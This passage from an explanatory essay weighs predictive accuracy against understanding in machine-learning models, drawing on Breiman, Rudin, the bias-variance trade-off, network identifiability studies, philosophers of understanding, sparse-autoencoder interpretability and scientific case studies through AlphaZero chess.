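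- The more freely each model can adjust to the data, the harder it is to tell which of several rival models is right.

Only the claim about grasping a model concerns its intrinsic interpretability. The other two concern external interpretability and could be true even if every model were very short.

### Do accurate models have to be complicated?

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, made the best-known case that prediction and understanding conflict. He divided statisticians into two cultures. One group assumes a form for the process that produced the data, such as a linear regression, and estimates its parameters. The other treats the process as unknown and looks for any procedure that predicts well. Breiman put 98% of statisticians in the first group, and thought that assuming a form had led them to many questionable conclusions.

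Breiman's main example was the decision tree, a flow chart of simple questions about the inputs that ends in a prediction. A random forest consists of a hundred or so trees, each grown with some randomness in the data and the questions, and it predicts whatever most of the trees predict. Breiman compared the two on data that neither had been fitted to:

| Task | Errors of a single tree | Errors of a forest |
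|---|---|---|
| Recognising letters | 12.4% | 3.4% |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 17.1% | 6.2% |
| Diagnosing breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Diagnosing diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% |

Breiman once showed Colorado judges a decision tree about court delays, and afterward heard one of them say that the tree was right about a slow district. Nobody could follow the votes of a random forest of a hundred trees in that way. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. Breiman called this conflict between interpretability and prediction the Occam dilemma.

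Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that the dilemma mostly doesn't exist, because when many different models predict about equally well, there is reason to expect that at least one of them is simple. Breiman had observed that there are often many such models, and called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which four witnesses tell different stories about the same event. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five of 30 variables to predict with, and usually many of the resulting equations have errors within 1% of the lowest. Breiman also trained one small neural network 100 times from different starting points and got 32 different solutions with about the same error on new data. He took this variety as a reason not to read any one of these models as a description of nature.

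The Rashomon set contains every model *f* of a given kind whose error is close to the lowest possible:

error(*f*) ≤ lowest error + ε

where the modeller chooses the small tolerance ε. If this set is large, it will probably contain some complicated model along with all the models that give nearly the same predictions. Simple functions can often approximate complicated ones, so at least one of those neighbours is likely to be simple.

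Suppose an output follows the curve *x* + 0.2*x*², with *x* spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best straight line, 1.2*x* − 0.033, approximates the curve with a mean squared error of about 0.0002. If the measurements have random errors of about 0.1, even the true curve has a mean squared error of 0.01 on new data, and the line's error is only 2% higher. The line is therefore in the Rashomon set if the tolerance is 5%. But if the random errors are about 0.001, the line's mean squared error is more than 200 times the curve's, and the line is outside the set at any sensible tolerance.

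Rudin's argument therefore depends on noise. Noise also helps the argument indirectly, by making complicated models do worse on new data. The modeller then has to search among simpler models, and a larger share of those look about equally good. The argument fails where outcomes contain little noise, as in image recognition, where a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. Rudin accepts that enormous networks are the best models for images and language. The argument also fails if no simple function closely approximates the ones that predict well.

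Breiman's results fit this distinction fairly well. The forest made less than a third as many mistakes as the tree at recognizing letters, where the right answer is nearly always clear, but almost as many at predicting diabetes. The comparison was a little unfair to trees, because Breiman's program picked one question at a time and never checked whether a different set would have made a better tree. Rudin points out that computers can now search for the best small tree and list all the good ones.

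Other evidence supports Rudin. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the company Fair Isaac, told Breiman in 2001 that all the models with 27 to 36 inputs had done equally well on new data, and that a scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman called this an exception, but Rudin thinks it is the norm. When she predicted manhole fires and explosions in New York, no complex method beat logistic regression (a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes). Dubova and colleagues likewise find little evidence that complex models are better at predicting who will reoffend than models with a few important variables.

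Recht (2026) disagrees in *Predictive Models Are Never Clean*. Breiman had listed practical problems from years of consulting, including next-day ozone levels, speech recognition and delays in criminal trials, and Recht thinks it is now obvious that neural networks would do better on all of them. That is plainly right for speech. But Recht gives no error rates, and ozone levels and court delays are the kind of noisy problem on which Rudin found no advantage, so the question is still open for those.

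### A forest, a regression and one measurement

One of Breiman's medical examples supports both sides. The data covered 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 measurements for each. Predicting that everyone survives gives an error of 20.6%. Logistic regression on all 19 measurements had an error of 17.4%, and a random forest had an error of 12.3%.

To find out which measurements the forest relied on, Breiman shuffled each measurement's values among the patients and checked how much the error rose. Shuffling the 12th or 17th measurement raised it most, and the two were so closely correlated that either could replace the other. The regression's coefficients suggested that the 7th and 11th mattered most, but a regression on those two alone had an error of 22.9%, worse than predicting that everyone survives.

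Breiman concluded that more accurate models give more reliable information about the process behind the data. However, logistic regression on the 12th measurement alone had an error of 15.7%, lower than the regression on all 19, and the forest misclassified only about five fewer patients. Breiman picked this measurement after looking at all the patients, so the figure may slightly understate the error. A doctor could remember this model. The forest was useful here mainly because it led Breiman to a simple model that the full regression had not revealed.

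None of this shows that the 12th measurement has anything to do with why patients died. When many models predict equally well, people can more easily find one they understand, but they have less reason to believe what it seems to show.

Rudin says that a model that predicts future crimes from past ones can be perfectly readable even though the past crimes do not cause the future ones. To learn which variables matter, Rudin's group fits many good models to many resampled versions of the data and reports how much each variable's importance varies among them. This is the same remedy as reporting what all the good fits to the fruit bill have in common, and it has the same weakness, since the models may share a mistake.

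### When a false model predicts better

Breiman's conclusion about accuracy and reliable information is not true in general, though it is reasonable when one model is barely more accurate than guessing, as with the hepatitis regression. In a 2010 article on the difference between explaining and predicting, the statistician Galit Shmueli showed why it can fail by splitting prediction error into three parts.

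Suppose an output equals *f*(*x*) plus a random error with variance σ², and a modeller fits some function *g* to a set of observations. Averaged over many such datasets, the squared error of *g* for a new observation at *x* is

σ² + (average of *g*(*x*) − *f*(*x*))² + variance of *g*(*x*)

The expected squared error of a prediction is the sum of the noise, the squared bias and the variance. There are no cross terms, because the noise in a new observation is independent of the fit and the fit's deviations from its own average cancel out. No model can remove the noise. Someone who wants to explain the system will mainly want to avoid bias, because a biased model misdescribes the true function *f* no matter how much data it is fitted to. For prediction, only the total matters, so it is worth accepting some bias if the variance falls by more than the squared bias rises.

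Take a case where the true relation is

*y* = 0.1*x* + error

with an error variance of 1 and an input *x* that has mean 0 and variance 1. A modeller has 50 observations. One option is to leave the effect out and always predict zero. This prediction is off by 0.1*x*, so the squared bias averages 0.01, and there is no variance because nothing is fitted. The other option is to estimate the slope. The estimate is right on average, but its variance is about 1/50, or 0.02, and this carries over to the predictions.

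| Model | Noise | Squared bias | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the effect out | 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 1.01 |
| Estimate the effect | 1 | 0 | about 0.02 | about 1.02 |

The false model predicts better than the true one. It is also simpler, so choosing it for its predictions means giving up a true model but still leaves one that people can understand.

The false model predicts better because data are scarce. With 100 observations the two models are about equal, and with 1,000 the variance falls to 0.001, so the true model wins. With 50, the modeller would not have learned much from the true model anyway, because the standard error of the slope is about 0.14, larger than the slope, and the estimate is negative about a quarter of the time. We can reasonably conclude from the false model's lower error that 50 observations are too few to estimate the effect, but not that the effect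 is zero. If *x* were the dose of a drug, a doctor would want to know about the effect even if it hardly improved forecasts.

The same trade-off occurs on a bigger scale in large models. A ridge penalty improves prediction by pulling parameters away from the values that fit best, even though those values may be closer to the truth. A similar trade-off can affect a model's structure. The orbit networks with long memories predicted better than the one with a memory of two, but they represented ellipses more accurately than forces.

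Recht complains that many forecasters now treat accurate predictions as proof of understanding. According to Recht, people originally wanted mechanistic models because they expected that knowing how something works would let them predict what it would do, including in situations nobody had seen. Inferring understanding from accurate predictions is less reliable. With the 50 observations, a forecaster would score better by believing that the drug does nothing.

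### Twenty networks and one set of answers

Neuroscientists often want to know which artificial network represents images most like people do. They usually take the numbers inside each network, adjust them to match people's judgments, and treat the network that then predicts those judgments best as the best account of human vision. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) tests whether this procedure picks the right network when the right answer is known.

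The study started with 4.5 million judgments in which a person looked at three photographs and chose the odd one out. For each photograph, the last layer of a vision network gives a list of numbers, called features. The similarity of two photographs is the number you get by multiplying each feature of one by the same feature of the other and adding up the results. The photograph outside the most similar pair is the most likely odd one out.

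Avitan and Golan did this for 20 networks, with different amounts of adjustment: leaving a network's features as they were, rescaling each one, or replacing them with weighted mixtures of all of them. The table gives the accuracy on new photographs, where guessing would be right 33% of the time. People disagree about these judgments, so even a perfect model would score about 68%.

| What happens to the features | Adjustable numbers, for 1,024 features | Average accuracy | Worst and best network |
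|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 43% | 37% and 54% |
| Rescaling | 1,024 | 49% | 40% and 56% |
| Mixing into 30 new features | 30,720 | 56% | 51% and 59% |
| Mixing into 1,024 new features | 1,048,576 | 55% | 51% and 60% |

Adjustment clearly improved prediction, although most of the million weights in the last row added nothing to what 30 mixtures could do. It also narrowed the gap between the best and worst networks from 17 percentage points to 9.

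Next, Avitan and Golan used one of the fitted networks, instead of people, to generate judgments with as much randomness as the real ones. They then fitted all 20 networks to these judgments from scratch and checked which one predicted best on new photographs. If the method works, the network that generated the judgments should predict them best. They did this 30 times with each network as the generator, for a total of 600 trials at each amount of data.

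With unrestricted mixing and a few thousand judgments, the network that predicted best was the right one in fewer than 20% of trials, compared with 5% for a network picked at random. With 100,000 judgments, the size of a typical small experiment, it was right less than half the time, and with 4.2 million, less than 80% of the time. The predictions therefore contained a lot of information about which network was right, but not enough to identify it reliably, even with millions of judgments.

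Avitan and Golan repeated the test with 500 features for every network, so that each had the same number of weights. The results did not improve, so differences in parameter count were not the cause. Fitting had moved all the networks towards the same pattern of similarities, and the networks it changed most tended to be the hardest to identify. Some networks were also the best predictor too often, and one regularly predicted other networks' judgments better than those networks did themselves.

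A coarser question was not much easier to answer. Avitan and Golan added ten networks to the set and asked only whether the winner had the same general design as the right network, either convolutional or transformer. It did in 70% of trials, compared with about 50% expected from guessing.

Restricting the fitting made the right network easier to identify but the predictions less accurate. Comparing networks without any fitting is less safe than this result makes it seem. Avitan and Golan applied each restriction when generating the judgments as well as when fitting the networks, so in the test without fitting, the right network already had exactly the right features. A neuroscientist can't assume this. The brain might use the same features as some network but weight them differently, and a test without fitting could then reject the best candidate. Real comparisons are also harder because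 none of the candidates is a human brain.

Collecting more judgments of the same kind helps only slowly. Avitan and Golan suggest choosing images on which the networks disagree. Recht similarly argues that, for data-driven models in general, ruling out explanations takes new data, and an experiment is usually the quickest way to get the right data.

### Hills and valleys that come and go

The same problem can occur within a single flexible model. Neuroscientists have shown this with a model of how a neuron's activity changes over time. In the model, a hidden quantity moves like a randomly jostled ball on a hilly landscape, and its position determines how often the neuron fires. A valley represents a state in which the activity tends to stay. The landscape can have any shape, and gradient descent fits it to the recorded spikes. The fitted landscape is easy to interpret, unlike a network's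 weights, so researchers can check directly whether it is right.

The researchers simulated spikes from a known landscape. During fitting, the correct valleys appeared first, followed by extra ones that the true landscape lacked. The extra valleys hardly affected predictions of held-out spikes, so a series of different landscapes predicted almost equally well. The usual procedure is to keep the landscape that best predicts the held-out data. This gave the right landscape for some simulated datasets and one with false valleys for others. Held-out data also contain random variation, so when many models are nearly tied, which one predicts best is partly luck.

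They then tried a different criterion, based on the idea that real features, unlike those that come from noise, should reappear in a second sample of data. They fitted the model to separate samples and compared landscapes of equal complexity, measured by how much structure each landscape gives the ball's path. The landscapes from different samples matched closely up to a certain complexity and diverged beyond it. The landscape at that boundary was close to the true one.

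The method was also used on recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys, where neurons alternate between busy and quiet periods. Earlier models could not show whether the activity fluctuates around one state or switches between several. The landscapes that best predicted held-out data differed from one part of the data to another. Those that were consistent across parts had two valleys, which suggests that the activity switches between states.

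Comparing samples in this way improves on choosing a model by prediction alone, but it can't reveal a mistake that all the fits share, such as wrongly assuming that one hidden quantity is enough. The method also needs a good measure of a fitted model's complexity, which is hard to define for an ordinary neural network.

### What would count as understanding

A huge model may predict a system extremely well. Whether it also lets anyone understand the system depends partly on what understanding is, and philosophers disagree about that.

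Henk de Regt gives the most practical account. He argues that scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a theory that is intelligible to them, and that a theory is intelligible if they can see roughly what follows from it without doing the full calculation. For example, someone who thinks of a gas as moving molecules can see that heating a sealed container raises the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. Intelligibility depends on the scientist's skill as well as on the theory. A model with billions of parameters would therefore be unintelligible today if nobody can anticipate its behaviour, but it could become intelligible if people learned to do so. De Regt also requires the explanation to be consistent and fit the evidence, but he doesn't require the theory to be true.

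Michael Strevens takes a stricter view, on which understanding why something happens means grasping a correct explanation that identifies what made the difference. The regression of LEGO prices on the age printed on the box fails this test, even though anyone can use it. On this view, a huge, accurate model gives no understanding until somebody extracts an explanation from it and grasps it. Good predictions are not enough to show that the explanation is correct, since the best predictor in Avitan and Golan's simulations was often the wrong network.

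Scientists constantly use idealisations, which are assumptions they know to be false. Angela Potochnik thinks these are helpful because they make it easier to see one causal pattern among the many that affect a real system. Someone studying a large effect, for example, can sensibly leave out a much smaller one. A huge, accurate model may include so many influences that no single pattern stands out, but a scientist might still use it to find a pattern and then describe that pattern with a simpler model.

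Simplifying a model seems reasonable in much of science, but it is risky when the scientist doesn't know which omissions are harmless. According to Dubova and colleagues, analysts who use overly simple models of brain activity can find rhythms where the activity is only changing slowly. They also describe a simulation of scientists with incorrect models, in which those who chose their next experiments at random ended up with better models than those who used their current model to choose.

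Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, are the most generous to large models. To understand something, in their view, is to have an internal model of how its parts are related that makes it possible to predict it. Whatever someone can predict, they don't need to store separately, so understanding also makes it possible to describe the data more briefly. If *L* stands for the length of a description in binary digits, a model *M* compresses the data *D* when

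*L*(*M*) + *L*(*D* given *M*) < *L*(*D*)

The second term is the length of the corrections needed to recover the data exactly from the model. In the spring experiment, recording ten readings to the nearest millimetre takes about 70 binary digits. Using the straight line takes about 40, with 20 for its two parameters and 20 for the reading errors. The ninth-degree polynomial fits perfectly and needs no corrections, but it doesn't compress the data because its ten parameters take up at least as much space as the readings did.

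Some very large models compress their data. The orbit network of Vafa and colleagues had 109 million parameters, which take up less than 2 billion bits at 16 bits each. Its training data took up at least 260 billion bits, and the network's accurate predictions of orbits greatly reduce how much of that data must be stored separately. But it predicted forces poorly, so compression alone evidently doesn't show what a person or model has understood.

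Queloz and Beckmann agree, and say that it matters which structure makes the compression possible. A stenographer could shorten Tycho Brahe's records of planetary positions by abbreviating the most common words, but would be no better at predicting where Venus will be. Kepler shortened them by finding the shapes of the orbits, and Newton found deeper laws that also covered moons, comets and falling objects. By this standard the orbit network understood something, since it could make predictions for planets that weren't in its training data, but its understanding was closer to Kepler's than to Newton's.

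Queloz and Beckmann call it opaque understanding when a model predicts very well but is too complicated to explain to anyone. They think the reasons people usually want something more elegant are largely social. Someone who can state a few principles can quickly show others that they understand a subject, and can teach it. A network trained only to predict doesn't have to do either, so it is not surprising that its workings are hard to follow. If this is right, better prediction does not in itself reduce understanding, but it can leave the understanding in a form that people cannot share.

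This distinction is useful, but it doesn't much help a scientist who wants to understand the system personally. A scientist can own a network that has an internal model of the planets without understanding how the planets move, just as someone can own a textbook without understanding its subject, and the network, unlike the textbook, wasn't written for people to read. Recht compares studying a network's weights to studying the bits of a zip file to understand the book inside it. The comparison is apt for single weights, but people can recover the book because they know how the compression works, whereas they first have to work out how a trained network encodes what it has learned.

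## Learning about the world by interpreting a large fitted network

A scientist who has an accurate network may still come to understand the system it models by studying the network. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan (2022) argues that understanding is limited mostly by "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. Sullivan rejects the common assumption that the network's complexity is the main obstacle.

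### Evidence that links a model to the world

Sullivan starts with a model from 1971, in which the economist Thomas Schelling put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard. Whenever more than 70% of a coin's neighbours were of the other kind, he moved it to the nearest empty square. By the time no more coins had to be moved, the board was segregated. The model is easy to understand, but at first it showed only how segregation could arise from individual preferences. It could not explain why any real city was segregated until about twenty years later, when researchers found some limited evidence that such preferences affect where people move.

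Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. One identifies melanoma from photographs of moles, reportedly better than dermatologists do. Doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so Sullivan thinks the network can help explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy.

Another network, Deep Patient, predicts diseases from medical records. Its makers trained it on about 700,000 patients and tested it on 76,214 patients and 78 medical problems, where it improved accuracy by 15%. But it had trouble predicting uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy. They suspected this was because doctors often screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so how often patients were tested didn't distinguish those who would develop it. If so, the network was partly relying on doctors' decisions to order tests, which are a poor guide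 to why people get ill.

The last network is meant to identify sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. Given five photographs each of a gay person and a straight person, it correctly identified the gay person 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Its makers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence orientation. However, the network also used grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with those hormones, and other evidence counts against the theory. Sullivan concludes that, despite its accuracy, the network gives no understanding of where sexual orientation comes from.

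These cases show that people can learn very different amounts from equally opaque networks, but not that opacity is harmless. Sullivan compares a network's opacity to not knowing how a climate model's software computes factorials, which doesn't matter as long as the answers are right. But a climate scientist knows what a factorial is and can check the software. Nobody has a comparable description of the function a trained network computes. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the output, can expose some mistakes, such as telling wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, but Sullivan accepts that they are only approximate.

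Opacity can also make it hard to reduce link uncertainty. Schelling's model came with a claim about preferences, so sociologists knew what to look for. Machine-learning models are driven by data and not by a theory or hypothesis, as Sullivan notes in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, a reply to critics. A doctor who wanted to test whether deep patient had found a cause of schizophrenia would first have to work out which patterns in the records it used. The melanoma network avoids this problem mainly because dermatologists knew about the link before the network was trained. If the network has found a new visual sign of cancer, researchers will have to identify the sign before they can investigate it.

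Beisbart argues in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* that predicting a phenomenon correctly is not enough to understand it. In 2021 a team trained networks to predict four weather variables over the whole globe, using almost no meteorology, and the forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading weather centre. Suppose such a network correctly predicts a thunderstorm. To understand why the storm happened, a forecaster must accept, with some justification, an explanation that is correct in its main points, and be able to use it, for example to infer what would have happened if the air had been drier. The network can provide this understanding only if it contains an explanation, and scientists usually don't know whether it does.

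Beisbart is discussing ordinary networks that people use only for their outputs, and agrees that scientists can use such networks in a longer investigation to find information that helps explain the phenomenon. Beisbart and Sullivan therefore disagree less than they first seem to. If Deep Patient has detected something important about schizophrenia, a researcher still has to find out what it is and show that it is true of patients.

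### Neurons that simple models describe badly

Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction Versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, is more pessimistic about interpreting these networks. One of the paper's two cases is the motor cortex, a part of the brain that controls movement. Engineers record its activity and use a program to infer the movement a person intends, so that the person can move a cursor or a robotic arm by intending to.

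For nearly three decades, engineers could use a simple model in which each neuron has a preferred direction and fires less the further the intended movement is from it. Suppose a neuron that prefers downward movement fires 40 more times a second than usual, and one that prefers leftward movement fires 10 more. Adding an arrow of length 40 pointing down to one of length 10 pointing left gives a movement about 14 degrees to the left of straight down. An engineer can see roughly what will happen without doing the calculation. But the model assumes that the preferred directions are evenly spread and that firing follows a cosine curve, and both assumptions are false.

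A neural network later moved the cursor faster and more accurately than the best conventional program, and it was less affected by day-to-day changes in the neurons' responses. But its makers cannot describe, even roughly, how the speed of an intended movement relates to the firing rate.

The other case is vision. Early models added up the light on the parts of a retinal cell's field of view that excite it and subtracted the light on the parts that inhibit it. They predicted responses to dots and bars, but not to natural scenes. A network trained on about 25 minutes of film predicted how these cells would respond to new film. Even when the training film was random flicker, like the static on an untuned television, the network was fairly good at predicting responses to natural scenes.

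Chirimuuta argues that the older models are easier to understand because scientists can draw a circuit that would behave as the model does, the assumptions are explicit, the calculations are mostly sums, and the formula is known. A network's full formula would help much less, because it would contain so many nonlinear terms that nobody could see what changing one would do. Chirimuuta therefore expects the trade-off between accuracy and ease of understanding to last. In reply to Rudin, Chirimuuta says that readable models of decisions about people are not a counterexample, because the cells' calculation is itself complicated and a simple model of it will be inaccurate.

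This is convincing as a comparison of one model with another. But the older models let a scientist predict what a cell will do only in the restricted conditions where they work. Chirimuuta accepts this, and concludes that a model can give understanding without being true. A scientist can also use both kinds of model, for example by running a million images through the network, looking for a simple pattern in its responses, and then checking whether the real cells show it. The network would then be a source of hypotheses, even if nobody understood all of it.

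### A wrong mechanism from an accurate network

A hypothesis of this kind can be wrong even if the network predicts well. *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (Virgili and Marre, 2025) describes a case involving ganglion cells, which carry signals from the retina to the brain. Some of these cells respond when a flash is missing from a regular series.

In 2019 Hidenori Tanaka and colleagues found that a deep network could reproduce this response. They worked out how much each part of the network contributed, and proposed that the response arises when bipolar cells with different timing feed into one ganglion cell. In 2024 Ebert and colleagues showed that the right timing depends instead on an amacrine cell, another kind of retinal cell, whose inhibitory connections weaken with repeated use.

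Virgili and Marre blame the flexibility of deep networks, whose channels can differ from the cells in the retina without changing the predicted responses. They suggest constraining future models with maps of the actual connections between neurons, which would rule out many networks whose channels don't match the cells.

Despite the mistake, the interpretation had some use because Tanaka and colleagues proposed a mechanism specific enough for later research to contradict. A biologist who knew only that the network predicted the response would have had no mechanism to test.

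### How a structure in a network can become evidence

Suppose a researcher finds a structure inside a network, such as a combination of internal numbers that is large whenever a protein contains a certain kind of binding site. Based on the argument about surplus parameters, the researcher could use three tests to judge whether this structure is evidence about proteins.

**Does the structure recur?** According to Premise 3, the features on which good fits differ come from whatever selected one fit. A structure that reappears when researchers retrain the network from new starting values probably doesn't come from those values. If it also appears in networks with a different architecture, trained on different samples of the data, it is less likely to come from the architecture or the accidents of one sample. This rules out only the choices that the researchers varied. A real structure can also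 fail to recur, as the force in the orbit networks did when researchers lengthened the networks' memory.

**Is it absent from control networks?** Premise 4 attributes the choice to the modeller's assumptions, which can include those in the method used to look inside the network. To check whether the method produced the result, researchers can apply it to an untrained network with the same architecture, or to one trained on scrambled data. For proteins, they could shuffle the amino acids within each sequence, which keeps their frequencies but destroys the binding sites.

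A positive result is stronger evidence when the method rarely finds the same structure in the controls. Suppose a method finds the structure in 90% of networks when the data contain it. If the method also finds it in 80% of the scrambled controls, a positive result multiplies the odds that the structure is real by 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. If the method finds it in only 5% of the controls, a positive result multiplies the odds by 18.

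**Does it predict a new experiment?** Under Premise 5, interpreting a model means reading its features as evidence about the system. But a network can learn real patterns that are about something else. Deep patient's reliance on doctors' decisions would probably recur in every retraining and be absent from an untrained network, because the records do contain that pattern. To find out whether the pattern concerns the disease, researchers would need different data, such as results from a study that tested everyone regardless of what their doctors ordered.

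Rival explanations should predict different results for the experiment. Showing the retina additional regular flashes would not have distinguished between the two explanations of its response to a missing flash, since both were meant to account for that response. Weakening the amacrine cell's inhibition could distinguish between them, because the response should change if that inhibition sets its timing.

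None of these tests requires the data to determine every parameter, because the researcher is making a claim about one structure, and thousands of weights could vary without affecting it.

### Sparse autoencoders

A researcher must choose a quantity before using a linear probe to look for it. Sparse autoencoders, which many researchers now use to study large networks, don't require this. For any input, a layer of a network produces a list of numbers, *h*. Individual numbers are often hard to interpret because each responds to several unrelated things. One explanation is that the network represents more features than the list has entries, with each feature represented as a direction that involves many entries.

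A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller model that tries to recover these directions. It rewrites the list as

*h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ

The constant *b* and the directions *d* are the same for every input, while the strengths *f*, which cannot be negative, differ between inputs. There are usually many more directions than entries in *h*. In the original kind of sparse autoencoder, training minimises

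(size of the reconstruction error)² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₘ)

so that most strengths are zero for any given input. A newer kind, called TopK, simply keeps a fixed number of the largest strengths. Researchers then look at the inputs for which a direction has the highest strength and guess what it stands for.

The method assumes that features are directions, that they add up and that only a few are present at a time. These assumptions can affect the answer, just as the rules for choosing fruit prices did. Suppose *h* has two entries and equals (1, 1), and the autoencoder can use the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). It could use the first two with a strength of 1 each, for a total of 2, or only the third with a strength of about 1.41. Both reproduce *h*, but using only the third gives a smaller penalty, so the autoencoder would use that one. If the two entries stood for separate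 properties of a protein that often occur together, the researcher would see one combined property.

The argument about surplus parameters also applies to interpreting the network. Just as many networks can fit the same data, many descriptions of what a network represents may be about equally good, even when its weights are completely fixed and known.

In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose tested how much this matters by training sparse autoencoders on the same network and data from different random starting values. In one test on part of Llama 3 8B, a language model whose layers produce lists of 4,096 numbers, the autoencoders had about 131,000 features, and only 30% of them were shared across starting values. The older autoencoders, which penalize the strengths of features, were more consistent than the TopK ones. Paulo and Belrose concluded that people should treat the features as a useful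 way of dividing up the network's internal numbers, not as a complete list of what the network uses.

A feature that appears in only one run may still be real, because each run might find a different subset of the real features. But a researcher who has trained only one autoencoder can't tell which of its features depend on the starting values.

Thomas Heap and colleagues, also in 2025, applied the control test by training sparse autoencoders on language models with random parameters, which had learned nothing. An automated procedure for describing features and scoring the descriptions often gave these models scores similar to those of trained ones. Even a random network produces different numbers for different words, so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds to one word, and such a feature is easy to describe. The description reflects the text, and perhaps nothing that training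 added. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend routinely comparing trained networks with random ones and separately measuring how abstract the features are.

### Results from protein, genome and physics networks

Biologists have used the same method on protein language models, which learn to fill in hidden amino acids in protein sequences. In the 2025 paper *InterPLM*, Elana Simon and James Zou trained sparse autoencoders on one of these models, ESM-2, and compared the features with a database of known facts about proteins. In a single layer, up to 2,548 features matched a total of 143 known concepts, including binding sites and functional domains. At most 46 of the layer's original units matched known concepts, and they covered only 15 concepts.

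Simon and Zou also ran a control in which they scrambled the weights of ESM-2. The autoencoders still found features for individual amino acids, but not for the more complex concepts. We would expect this difference if ESM-2 had learned those concepts from the sequences. This is strong evidence about what ESM-2 represents, but comparing features with the database could confirm only what biologists had already recorded there. Other features matched nothing in the database, and some suggested labels missing for particular proteins. These may be new knowledge, but they need testing on the proteins themselves.

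Genome models have given similar results. Evo 2, released in 2025, has up to 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. That is over 200 letters per parameter, although related genomes are far from independent. Its makers found features that respond to viral DNA inside bacterial genomes and to the boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of genes, and they used similar features to annotate the woolly mammoth genome. The model learned these categories without gene labels, but biologists had already found most of them in other ways.

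Dusty plasma is an electrically charged gas with small solid particles floating in it. In a 2025 study, Wentao Yu, Eslam Abdelaleem, Ilya Nemenman and Justin Burton tracked these particles in three dimensions in the laboratory and trained neural networks to infer the forces on them. They built in the symmetries of the experiment and allowed the force of one particle on another to differ from the force in the opposite direction, which can happen because the surrounding plasma also takes part in the interaction. The model accounted for over 99% of the variation in the measured accelerations.

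They then used the fitted forces to infer each particle's mass in two independent ways, and the results agreed. Harper thinks this kind of agreement made Newton's theory convincing. The inferred forces also contradicted common theoretical assumptions. For example, theorists had often assumed that particle size doesn't affect how quickly the force weakens with distance, but in the experiment it did. Researchers could interpret the parts of this model, like those of Lemos and colleagues' orbit model, because they had designed them to stand for forces.

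Felix Wong, James Collins and colleagues used networks to identify a chemical structure, then confirmed it by testing new compounds. In a study published in 2024, they measured how well 39,312 compounds stopped the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* from growing and whether the compounds harmed human cells. They trained networks on the results and used them to predict the effects of about 12 million other compounds. For the most promising ones, they searched for the part of each molecule responsible for its high prediction.

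The researchers then tested 283 compounds. The ones that worked were concentrated in the groups that shared such a part, and one group also reduced drug-resistant infections in mice. The experiment supports a claim about which part of the molecule matters, as well as the predictions for individual compounds. A chemist can use that claim to choose or design further molecules. The claim doesn't explain how the molecules kill bacteria, which the researchers investigated in separate experiments.

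### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

People can't gain understanding from a structure they can't grasp, even if it is true. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people could learn something from AlphaZero, a program that became better than any human at chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Chess suits this test because players have built up knowledge of it for centuries and it is fairly easy to check whether a move is good.

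AlphaZero chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that could explain a whole plan rather than a single move. They represented a concept as a direction in the network's internal numbers, along which positions in the line of play AlphaZero chose scored higher than those in a line it rejected. Among such directions, they picked the one whose entries had the smallest sum of absolute values. Like the sparse autoencoders, their method relies on the assumption that concepts are directions and favors sparse ones. They acknowledge that it may miss concepts the network represents in other ways.

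They then kept only the concepts that were new and teachable. A concept counted as new if it involved patterns in the network's internal numbers that occurred in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones. It was teachable if teaching it to another AI system that hadn't yet learned it helped that system choose moves in new positions. This second filter also checks the method, since an arbitrary direction would be unlikely to help.

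Four of the world's top grandmasters then tried chess puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in example positions and tried more puzzles. In one example, most players would capture a pawn on the side of the board where the fighting is. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back, preparing to regroup its pieces on the other side. All four found more of AlphaZero's moves after studying the examples, and their comments suggested that they understood and appreciated its plans.

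The study compared four players before and after, so some of their improvement could have come from practice with this kind of puzzle. A player could also choose the same move as AlphaZero for a different reason. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) reports that it is difficult to judge how complete the players' understanding was, and that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles. A scientist would also have to explain the new idea to colleagues, whereas a grandmaster can play the move without explaining it.

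Still, the study is evidence against the idea that whatever a superhuman network has learned must be beyond human understanding. Schut and colleagues found that many of the concepts combined familiar chess ideas in ways that go against the usual principles, which may be why grandmasters could learn them from examples. AlphaZero learned from chess itself, so there was no gap between its training data and the game the grandmasters wanted to understand, and the study therefore doesn't bear on link uncertainty.

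### Physics solutions that nobody understands

The physicist Mario Krenn uses computers to design experiments and has had mixed success in learning from the results. In *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, Krenn and Champion (2026) describe a result published in 2017, a new way of entangling photons that one of his programs found. Understanding a design like this usually took weeks. After Krenn read de Regt's account of understanding, his group built an algorithm to produce designs that would be intelligible in de Regt's sense.

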